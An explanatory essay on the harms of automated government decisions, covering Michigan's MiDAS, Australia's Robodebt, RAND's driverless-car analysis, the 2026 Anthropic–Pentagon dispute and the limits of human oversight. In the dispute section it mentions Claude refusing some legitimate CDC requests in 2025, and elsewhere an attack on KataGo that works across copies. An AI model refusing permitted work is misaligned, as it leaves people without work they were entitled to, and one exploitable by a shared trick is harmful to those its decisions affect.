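### Michigan's fraud findings

A second difference concerns scale and speed. The number of people a faulty system harms is roughly

error rate × decisions per month × months until someone stops it

A caseworker who misunderstands a rule may decide a few hundred cases before a colleague notices. A program that misapplies a rule can get many more cases wrong, as has happened in two governments.

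From October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described how it worked:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
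2. A claimant had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If she didn't, the program recorded that she had deliberately committed fraud.
3. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she had also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information.
4. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If she didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, it took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

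Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of determining. Many people also learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline had passed. The agency posted some notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work.

The agency turned off its automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

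| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 wrongful findings. The first row alone is about 1,550 wrongful accusations for every month the program ran. The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

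According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. So MiDAS often identified real overpayments but mistook them for fraud. This mistake was serious because the finding of fraud triggered the penalty. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay the debts MiDAS had assigned them.

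The table can't establish that human investigators were the reason their cases had half the error rate. The cases that reached an investigator may have been different from the start, and staff made their findings with the same decision rules as the program and often the same bad figures. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the reversals the agency had made by then in cases with staff involvement came from its practice of spreading wages reported for a whole quarter evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked in January and claimed in March therefore seemed to have been working in March.

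The appeals had already made the problem clear by the time the state's auditor published a critical report in February 2016. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, and that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. People who appeal are more likely to have a good case, so 8% understates how often the agency was right. Even so, a rate that low should have led the state to stop the program months earlier.

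### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made nearly the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme looked for overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) says it relied heavily on "income averaging". Suppose a student earns 26,000 Australian dollars from July to December, then claims benefits from January to June while earning nothing. Averaging divides the year's income on her tax record by 26 fortnights and assigns 1,000 dollars to each, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. This produces a debt she doesn't owe, and she may have to find payslips from years ago to disprove it.

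An expert who reported to the royal commission points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that income averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which many people on benefits, especially students, don't have. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

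The inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 but does not explain how the government counted them.

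People soon noticed the fault. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government stopped relying on averaged income alone only in November 2019. It agreed in 2020 to cancel the debts. In the meantime, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the scheme kept sending the same kind of demand to others.

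### What carries over to modern AI

Neither system had learned anything from data; officials chose both rules. The court in Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's central error was a division sum. These cases are therefore weak evidence about the hidden faults of learned models. They also aren't examples of a good average concealing a critical weakness, because the averages were terrible. Three findings picked at random from the 40,195 that MiDAS made alone would have had about a one in 300 chance of all being right.

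She would have had to check the findings properly, though, by asking whether there was evidence of intent and of wages for each week. An official who applied the agency's own rules to the same file would have confirmed most of them. Checking a system against its own assumptions is a weak test, whether the system uses simple division or a neural network.

A machine can also repeat an error across far more cases than a person can. Michigan's health department began using an AI tool to check food-assistance payments before they go out. Michigan Public reports that the tool reviewed 17,500 payments in three months, which officials said was far more than a person or team could review in a year. The department says the tool caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 reviews. It may well be accurate, but the American Civil Liberties Union has asked for evidence that it works, particularly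 on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. If the tool does have a fault there, it will repeat that fault at the same speed.

Faults are harder for outsiders to find in a learned model than in a system with written rules. A lawyer who obtained MiDAS's decision rules could see that they counted silence as fraud. Nobody can read a neural network that way, so outsiders have to infer its faults from records of many decisions.

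### One trick for every copy

A false claim that fools the software will work in any office that runs the same program, whereas fooling one caseworker teaches a fraudster little about the next. Suppose caseworkers and software each accept 5% of false claims. A fraudster who sends caseworkers 100 false claims would get about five payments and 95 refusals that might start an investigation. But the false claims that the software accepts may all be of one type, and a fraudster who has found that type could submit 100 of them and be paid every time. The attack on KataGo also worked against other strong Go programs.

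A machine's vulnerability to mass attacks matters only where somebody gains from a failure. Fraudsters gain from errors in benefit payments, and some applicants would gain from fooling a hiring program, but nobody gains from making a sepsis alarm miss a patient. People are also vulnerable to mass attacks, such as scam emails sent to thousands of them.

An agency can also make the trick less profitable without knowing what it is. If it sends a random 5% of approved claims to a caseworker who can recognise the fraud, the chance that 100 false claims all get through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Once someone has found the weakness, the agency can block the trick in every office the same day, much faster than it could retrain a thousand caseworkers. The block may not last, because attackers may find variations of the trick, as KataGo's attackers kept doing.

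### Reasons, and someone to appeal to

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, attack the human-fallibility reply more directly. They call it the "Awful Human Argument" and say that it treats a machine's decision as a better version of a person's, when the two are different in kind. Software can use only facts that someone has turned into data, and a record of what a person did often omits why she did it. MiDAS is an extreme case, because the reason for a wrong answer on a form determined whether it was fraud or a mistake.

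They also doubt that "accuracy" means anything for some decisions. Whether a defendant committed a crime has a right answer, but how long he should spend in prison depends on what punishment is for. A program can predict whether he will offend again, but not how much that prediction should affect his sentence. Without a right answer, there is no error rate to compare, so the program can't be defended on the grounds that human judges make mistakes too. Judges who rely on the prediction may also give it too much weight because it is the only part of the decision expressed as a number.

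Solove and Matsumi argue that consistency, which defenders of algorithms regard as a strength, makes bias worse. A biased recruiter affects the people who come to her and may decide differently on another day, while a biased program applies the same bias to everyone in a group every time. This extends the earlier point about correlated errors to groups.

Solove and Matsumi's claims about what machines can't take in have held up less well than the rest of their argument. A language model can read a claimant's letter explaining that she misunderstood the form, which MiDAS couldn't do. But the model may still give the letter the wrong weight, and models' medical advice can change with a patient's tone. The argument about sentencing doesn't depend on the technology. It doesn't extend to driving, though, and Solove and Matsumi say they are generally not discussing decisions of that sort.

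Even when a decision has a right answer, people need a way to get a wrong decision corrected. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who had collected unemployment benefits in Michigan for about six months. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had obtained them by deception and owed $19,910. He appealed in time, but the hearings office sent the appeal back to the agency, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It did not review the information he had submitted until September, when it concluded that he had been entitled to every payment and returned the money it had taken.

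The notices that MiDAS generated explained why the agency thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought she had lied. It is hard to answer an accusation without knowing what it is based on. Delay can also make an appeal worthless. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion essay in The Contrarian, describes how Indiana's automated system cut off Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died.

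With or without software, an agency can choose whether to give clear reasons and whether to wait for an appeal before collecting. But automation lets it issue accusations with little staff time, while people still have to hear the replies. Unless an agency hires more people to hear appeals when it automates decisions, a backlog like Michigan's is likely.

### What people say they want

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025 for *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026). Each person considered one of four situations and rated how acceptable it would be for an employee or an automated system to assess the risk involved. These shares found each arrangement at least somewhat acceptable:

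| Decision | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

The preference for people was large in hiring and mortgages, smaller in sentencing, and absent in insurance. Respondents wrote that a person can recognise that someone's circumstances have changed, or that a young adult or recent immigrant has had no time to build a credit history. Some worried that an automated score would be hard to understand and therefore hard to appeal. Respondents also mentioned employees' prejudices, moods and sales quotas as reasons to prefer a machine.

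The survey is weak evidence that people consider a machine's mistakes worse. Respondents judged hypothetical cases and weren't told to assume that the human and the machine made equally many errors. Someone who preferred the human may simply have expected fewer mistakes, or may have shown the robophobia that Woods describes. Respondents' comments about context and appeal suggest that other reasons also mattered, but don't show how much.

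Another part of the survey fits the human-fallibility reply better. When respondents had to choose between an accurate system that favoured one group and an unbiased one that was often wrong, between 68% and 80% chose the accurate one, depending on the situation. In the survey's example, the biased system favoured brunettes, and people might well have answered differently if the bias had been about race.

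### When correction reaches everyone

The features that make a machine's errors dangerous also make those errors easier to measure and correct. A well-known example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. It gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores qualified automatically. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

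Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' scores with their actual health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program, which didn't use race, predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But care for Black patients with the same illnesses had cost less, partly because they had less access to it, so the program rated them as healthier. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

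The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of those predictions would have found little wrong. The fault was in choosing to predict cost, and the researchers could see it because they had both the scores and the medical records of tens of thousands of patients. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84% on a national set of patient data.

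No one could have done this with the private judgments of thousands of doctors, because doctors don't record a score for each patient and there is no single prediction to replace. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could add patients whom the program had ranked lower, but this undid only a small part of the bias.

But the 84% comes from a trial on data. It shows that a correction was available, but somebody still had to install it in each hospital. The discovery also depended on outsiders who had access to the records and thought to compare costs with health. In Robodebt, the fault was well known for three years and went uncorrected, though correcting it would have taken a single decision. A correction also changes only future decisions. Michigan stopped its automatic findings in a day but needed two years to review the old ones.

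People share biases too, so the gap between ten separate recruiters and one shared program is smaller than the example of the ten employers suggested. Suppose recruiters everywhere distrust foreign-sounding names, and each wrongly rejects half of the qualified applicants who have one. If they otherwise decide independently, the chance that all ten reject such an applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. That is about ten million times the chance with fully independent recruiters who each reject 10%, but a hundredth of the one in ten chance with a shared program. Even prejudiced recruiters differ in whom they reject, so most of these applicants would still get past at least one.

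Institutions can remove those differences without automating anything. Before MiDAS, a consulting firm advised Michigan's agency to reverse a "culture where staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought such findings were too hard on claimants. The firm also recommended that an examiner review the program's decisions. But the agency let the program decide most cases alone, and its investigators worked from the same rules in the rest. An agency that wants human judgment to limit correlated errors has to leave its staff free to reach a different answer.

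## What does waiting cost, and when is it worth it?

Delaying an AI system can also harm people, so an agency that doesn't yet know where its new software fails has to decide how long to keep testing it. Researchers have worked out the harm from waiting in most detail for driverless cars.

### RAND's case against waiting for near-perfect cars

More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. That year Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked how many lives the country might lose if it waited for perfect driverless cars, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared three policies, in which regulators would let the public use driverless cars once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

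Kalra and Groves built a model that projects yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions, such as how much people will drive, how quickly they will switch to driverless cars, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether cars already on the road can be upgraded. They examined 500 combinations of these assumptions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes their main results. The 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every combination they tried in the long term, often by more than half a million lives.

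RAND illustrated the result with two of these futures:

| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, waiting delays the near-perfect car by only five years, but it delays the first sale by twenty. The delay in sales matters because people replace their cars slowly. If driverless cars are 10% safer and drive 5% of all miles, they prevent about 185 of 37,000 deaths a year. If they are 90% safer and drive half of all miles, they prevent about 16,650. Early release therefore saves few lives at first but many later, because more people already own driverless cars when the technology becomes very safe. This assumes that owners can upgrade the cars they have.

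The 500 scenarios are weaker evidence than 500 observations would be, because each one is a set of assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that their model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. Much of the result also follows from assuming that the cars are safer than human drivers on the day of release, since every mile they take over then saves lives on average. Waiting can save as many lives only if it leads to much safer cars or much faster adoption. Kalra and Groves found that waiting led to about as many deaths as early release only if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

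Self-driving cars that are safer per mile can still increase total deaths if people travel more because they no longer have to drive. With 10% fewer deaths per mile and 15% more miles, deaths would rise by 3.5% (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035).

Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report, which went through peer review. The report also qualified its headline result, saying that a 10% threshold may be too permissive, given what the public expects of machines, and that a middle ground might save the most lives.

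### How well have RAND's assumptions held up?

Kalra and Groves expected driverless cars to improve mainly by driving, and to improve faster once many people used them. Waymo's experience supports the first expectation. It developed its cars on public roads, and they now have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers where they operate. The school-bus fault shows that a new version can also be worse than the last in some situations.

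Widespread use has turned out to be less important than in RAND's example. With a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, Waymo has reached the level of safety that RAND's strictest policy would require, at least for serious injuries on mapped city streets. In RAND's example, cars reached that level in 2035, fifteen years after going on sale to the public. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that waiting would cause few or no extra deaths, but this now looks a good deal more plausible. Waymo carried passengers while it was still learning, though, so its record supports a small early release better than it supports a ban.

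RAND's 10% policy also requires somebody to know that the cars are 10% safer before the public uses them. Nobody can establish this for deaths, because confirming a 10% improvement would take about 50 billion miles of driving, based on RAND's earlier figures for improvements of 5% and 20%. At Waymo's pace in mid-2025, that would take nearly 500 years. A regulator could measure injuries much sooner, but would then have to assume that deaths fall by a similar proportion.

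RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had passed such a threshold. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association raised the same problem when he called the analysis "deeply speculative", in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). This uncertainty is the best argument for a stricter threshold, because a car that appears 10% safer in tests may really be 10% more dangerous, whereas one that appears 75% safer is very probably at least somewhat safer. RAND's comparison leaves out this advantage of stricter policies, because its model assumes that cars are as safe as the regulator believes.

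Early release saves lives only if people don't turn against the cars. Kalra warned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. So far no backlash has halted the industry. Arizona stopped Uber's tests after the fatal crash of 2018, but Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Nobody knows how the public would react to a fault that killed people in many identical cars at once.

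### A rule for deciding when to wait

RAND's model has an input for the cars' average safety but none for a hidden weakness. A short illustrative formula can include both, though all its numbers are invented.

Suppose caseworkers' mistakes cost 100 families their homes each year, and the ordinary mistakes of new software would cost 60. Call these yearly harms h and s. If the agency waits T years before using the software, the wait costs

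(h − s) × T

With a wait of two years, that is 40 × 2 = 80 homes.

The software may also have a hidden weakness. Let p be the chance that it does, w the number of homes the weakness would cost in a year, and t the number of years before someone catches it in use. If the agency releases the software now, the expected loss from the weakness is p × w × t. Let q be the chance that testing finds and removes the weakness. If the agency tests first, the expected loss falls to (1 − q) × p × w × t. So waiting saves the difference:

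q × p × w × t

The agency should wait if this is larger than (h − s) × T. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a hidden weakness that would cost 1,000 homes a year:

| Time to catch the weakness in use (t) | Chance that testing removes it (q) | Homes saved by waiting | Homes lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 50 | 80 | Release |
| 1 year | 100% | 200 | 80 | Wait |
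| 1 year | 30% | 60 | 80 | Release |

If testing is certain to remove the weakness, waiting is worthwhile only if the weakness would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 0.4 years, or just under five months. If it would go unnoticed for a year, waiting is worthwhile only if testing has more than a 40% chance of removing it.

The time it takes to catch a weakness depends at least as much on the institution as on the software. Waymo installed its school-bus fix about three months after the software release that caused the problem, though violations continued. Michigan let its fraud program make automatic findings for 22 months, and Australia kept using income averaging for almost three years after heavy public criticism. An agency that ignores the appeals it loses therefore has more reason to wait than one that acts on them, even if both buy the same program.

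Agencies should also be careful not to overestimate q. KataGo's developers knew about its weakness and trained against it, yet new attackers still won. Extra testing also tends to help less and less, since testers usually find the obvious faults first. Suppose a three-month trial has a 50% chance of removing the weakness, and a further 21 months would raise that to 60%. If the weakness would otherwise last for a year after deployment, the trial would lose 10 homes and save 100, while the extra 21 months would lose 70 and save 20. The agency should therefore run the three-month trial and deploy the system when it ends.

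If the software is no better than the caseworkers, waiting does no harm by this measure, so even a small chance of finding a weakness justifies it. The formula underestimates the harm of waiting if the software can improve only through real use, as RAND assumed about cars, because a two-year delay then postpones all the later improvements too.

The expected losses are averages over very different outcomes. If the agency releases the software now and a weakness would take a year to catch, it faces an 80% chance of losing no homes to the weakness and a 20% chance of losing 1,000. An official might reasonably wait to avoid that gamble, even if releasing now has a slightly lower expected loss.

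The totals also don't show who loses a home. Caseworkers' mistakes may affect all kinds of claimants, while the software's hidden weakness may harm only people paid every four weeks. In the first row of the table, releasing the software saves 30 homes on average, but the agency protects some families by putting others at risk, without asking any of them. A lost home is also harder to put right than a late payment. The agency could count one eviction as 50 late payments or as 500, but it can't get that number from the formula.

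### Treating release as an experiment

The values p and w are the hardest to estimate because they describe a weakness nobody has found. Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that this is normal for new technology. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to judge its risks and benefits. Introducing it is then a social experiment, even if nobody calls it one. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) gives the example of the iPhone, which Apple could sell without the decade of trials that a new cancer drug would have needed, although nobody knew how smartphones would affect society.

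Van de Poel starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know what its effects will be. Later they know the effects, but they may have come to depend on the technology so much that it is hard to change. Trying harder to predict the effects helps only up to a point, because some will still come as a surprise. Van de Poel therefore recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting it. He drew up sixteen conditions for doing this responsibly, based on ethical codes for medical research on people:

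| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first; monitor the results while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the experiment; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid becoming locked in; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
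| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let those affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Protect vulnerable people, keep them out of the experiment or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Medical research normally requires each participant's consent, but Van de Poel thinks this can't work for most technologies. Nobody can identify everyone a driverless car might hit, and requiring each person's consent would let one person block something that greatly benefits everyone else. People also can't give informed consent to unknown risks. He replaces individual consent with democratic approval, and adds the other conditions on autonomy and justice so that a majority can't simply impose the risks on a minority.

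Several of the conditions would change the numbers in the formula. Monitoring a system and being willing to stop it would shorten t, and a small first release would reduce w. Suppose the agency in the example gives the software 5% of claims for a year. It gives up 95% of the benefit of a year's full release, which is 38 homes. If there is a hidden weakness, 50 homes are lost instead of 1,000, which makes the expected loss from a weakness 10 homes. The total expected loss is 48 homes, compared with 80 for the two-year wait and 200 for a full release. This assumes that the small trial would reveal the weakness within the year, as full use would, but a rare fault may well not show up in 5% of claims.

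Michigan's fraud program violated many of van de Poel's conditions. Claimants had no way to withdraw, many learned of the decisions against them too late to appeal, and the agency kept using the program while it was losing most of the appeals. Waymo did better, since it started with few cars, can update all of them at once, and carries passengers who can take another taxi if they distrust its cars. But a child getting off a school bus can't withdraw from the experiment, and Waymo refused when the Austin school district tried to influence the experiment by asking for restricted hours.

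Van de Poel describes the sixteen conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, and as a framework for argument rather than a checklist. He doesn't rank them, so two people could accept all sixteen and still disagree about whether to release the software.

The framework is also one-sided, which matters for the human-fallibility reply. People hit by drunk drivers never approved of human driving as an experiment either, and they can't withdraw from it. Van de Poel requires a reasonable expectation that a new technology will do some good, but he doesn't ask anyone to count the people harmed while it is held back. His reason is that weighing benefits against risks requires knowledge that people usually lack at this stage. But where the harm done by the existing method is well documented, as it is on the roads, leaving that harm out favours delay.

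### Anthropic, the Pentagon and autonomous weapons

Van de Poel wants democratic bodies to approve an experiment. In early 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers disagreed about what happens when the government wants to go ahead and the developer doesn't.

The AI company Anthropic had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies with its Claude models since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

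On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it.

Anthropic's chief executive refused publicly two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each of the two restrictions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would remain even if the software worked perfectly. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, might one day prove critical to national defence, but said that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered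 to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, and said it had not accepted. He also said the weapons would need proper oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist.

Amodei's position on weapons is therefore a moderate version of the case for waiting, and there are good reasons for it. Death is irreversible, and the people a weapon might kill by mistake cannot opt out. Enemies have a strong incentive to search for inputs that make the weapon fail, and an input that works against one copy may work against all of them. In his emails to the Pentagon, Amodei said that Anthropic based the limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which a developer is well placed to know.

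But Amodei gave no failure rates in his public statement, and did not compare Claude with soldiers on any task. Without such a comparison, nobody can test Woods's suggestion that these weapons might spare civilians, or say what would be lost by waiting. Better evidence wouldn't satisfy critics such as the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who object that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such weapons do, however reliable they are.

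The Pentagon mainly argued that the law determines how the armed forces may fight, that elected leaders answer for the decisions, and that a contractor should not have a veto over them. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the Pentagon also said it had no intention of removing humans from decisions about targets. So the dispute was over who could decide to use Claude in this way, not over a weapon the Pentagon had said it would build.

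*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation could get soldiers killed, so a safety restriction may look to the Pentagon like a critical weakness. The government pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The two restrictions on the Pentagon's work were contract terms, and the court found that Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the Pentagon used it.

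The reliability argument and the authority argument are compatible, because a government can have the right to decide how AI is used and still choose a lawful use that the model can't perform safely. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Van de Poel's framework supports both sides in part. Its condition of democratic approval favours leaving the decision to the government, while its conditions that risks be contained and first studied in other ways favour delay. But the civilians most at risk from an American weapon would mostly live in other countries, and the US government doesn't represent them.

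### What the courts decided

On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. Lin (2026) had temporarily blocked the measures in March, while leaving the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. In her final ruling on August 27, she held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the law at issue, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI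 model. Lin thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage, because days before the ban Hegseth had proposed using a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in this case has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the motive is good. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals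 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean something subversive or deceptive, like the acts listed beside it in the law. She warned that under a broader reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

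The two definitions explain why one designation fell and the other stood, and the appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute. Lin also held that the government should have let the company respond first, but the appeals court thought it was enough to let the company challenge the designation afterwards.

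Neither ruling settled whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. The question came up only indirectly, at a hearing in May, when Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had cited its models' unreliability as a reason to keep them out of autonomous weapons, but these judges suggested that unpredictability was a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the company.

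The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, and the case was still open that month.

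Anthropic's refusal does not make the Pentagon wait, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Nolan reported in February that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts allowing all lawful uses, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he would seek the same two limits. The Pentagon would wait only if the government chose to or if all the capable suppliers insisted on it. The September ruling makes it less likely that they all will. If the ruling stands, a company that trains a restriction into its model because it doubts the model's reliability risks losing its defence business, while a competitor with the same doubts can keep quiet and take the contract.

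## Is there a middle course between waiting and handing over the decision?

As a middle course, many agencies let new software propose a decision and ask a person to catch its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that a person must be free to disagree with the machine, and seven require the person's involvement to be "meaningful".

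Human oversight is the middle course closest to the mildest version of the case for waiting, because it is meant to limit the damage from undiscovered weaknesses. It works only if the person overseeing the software notices its mistakes.

### Why better software is harder to supervise

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. A nurse makes an error of omission if she overlooks a patient's sepsis because the alarm did not go off. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she signs a refusal that the system recommended, even though payslips in the file show it is wrong.

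Reviewers can miss errors for several reasons. If the software gets 1% of claims wrong, a caseworker who spends three minutes on each file will see about one wrong decision every five hours. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare faults for more than about half an hour. She also pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge whether the machine got it right. People who only supervise lose practice at the task, and the more often the software is right, the more they trust it.

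As a tool improves, its supervisor becomes less able to catch the errors that remain. Philosophers have called this the control problem. It affects experts as much as novices, and training does not remove it. Adding a second supervisor may not help either, because people who share a task tend to leave the effort to each other.

A few invented numbers show how this can cancel out an improvement in the software:

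| Software's error rate | Share of errors the caseworker catches | Errors that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 3% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In the second row, the software makes less than a third as many mistakes as in the first, but more of them reach claimants. Software is risky when it is good enough for people to trust but still needs checking.

"Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" (2019) concludes that, with few exceptions, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human at the task. One exception is a tool so visibly unreliable that people stay alert when using it, though the paper urges caution there too. The paper also suggests dividing a decision into parts and automating only those that software does almost perfectly.

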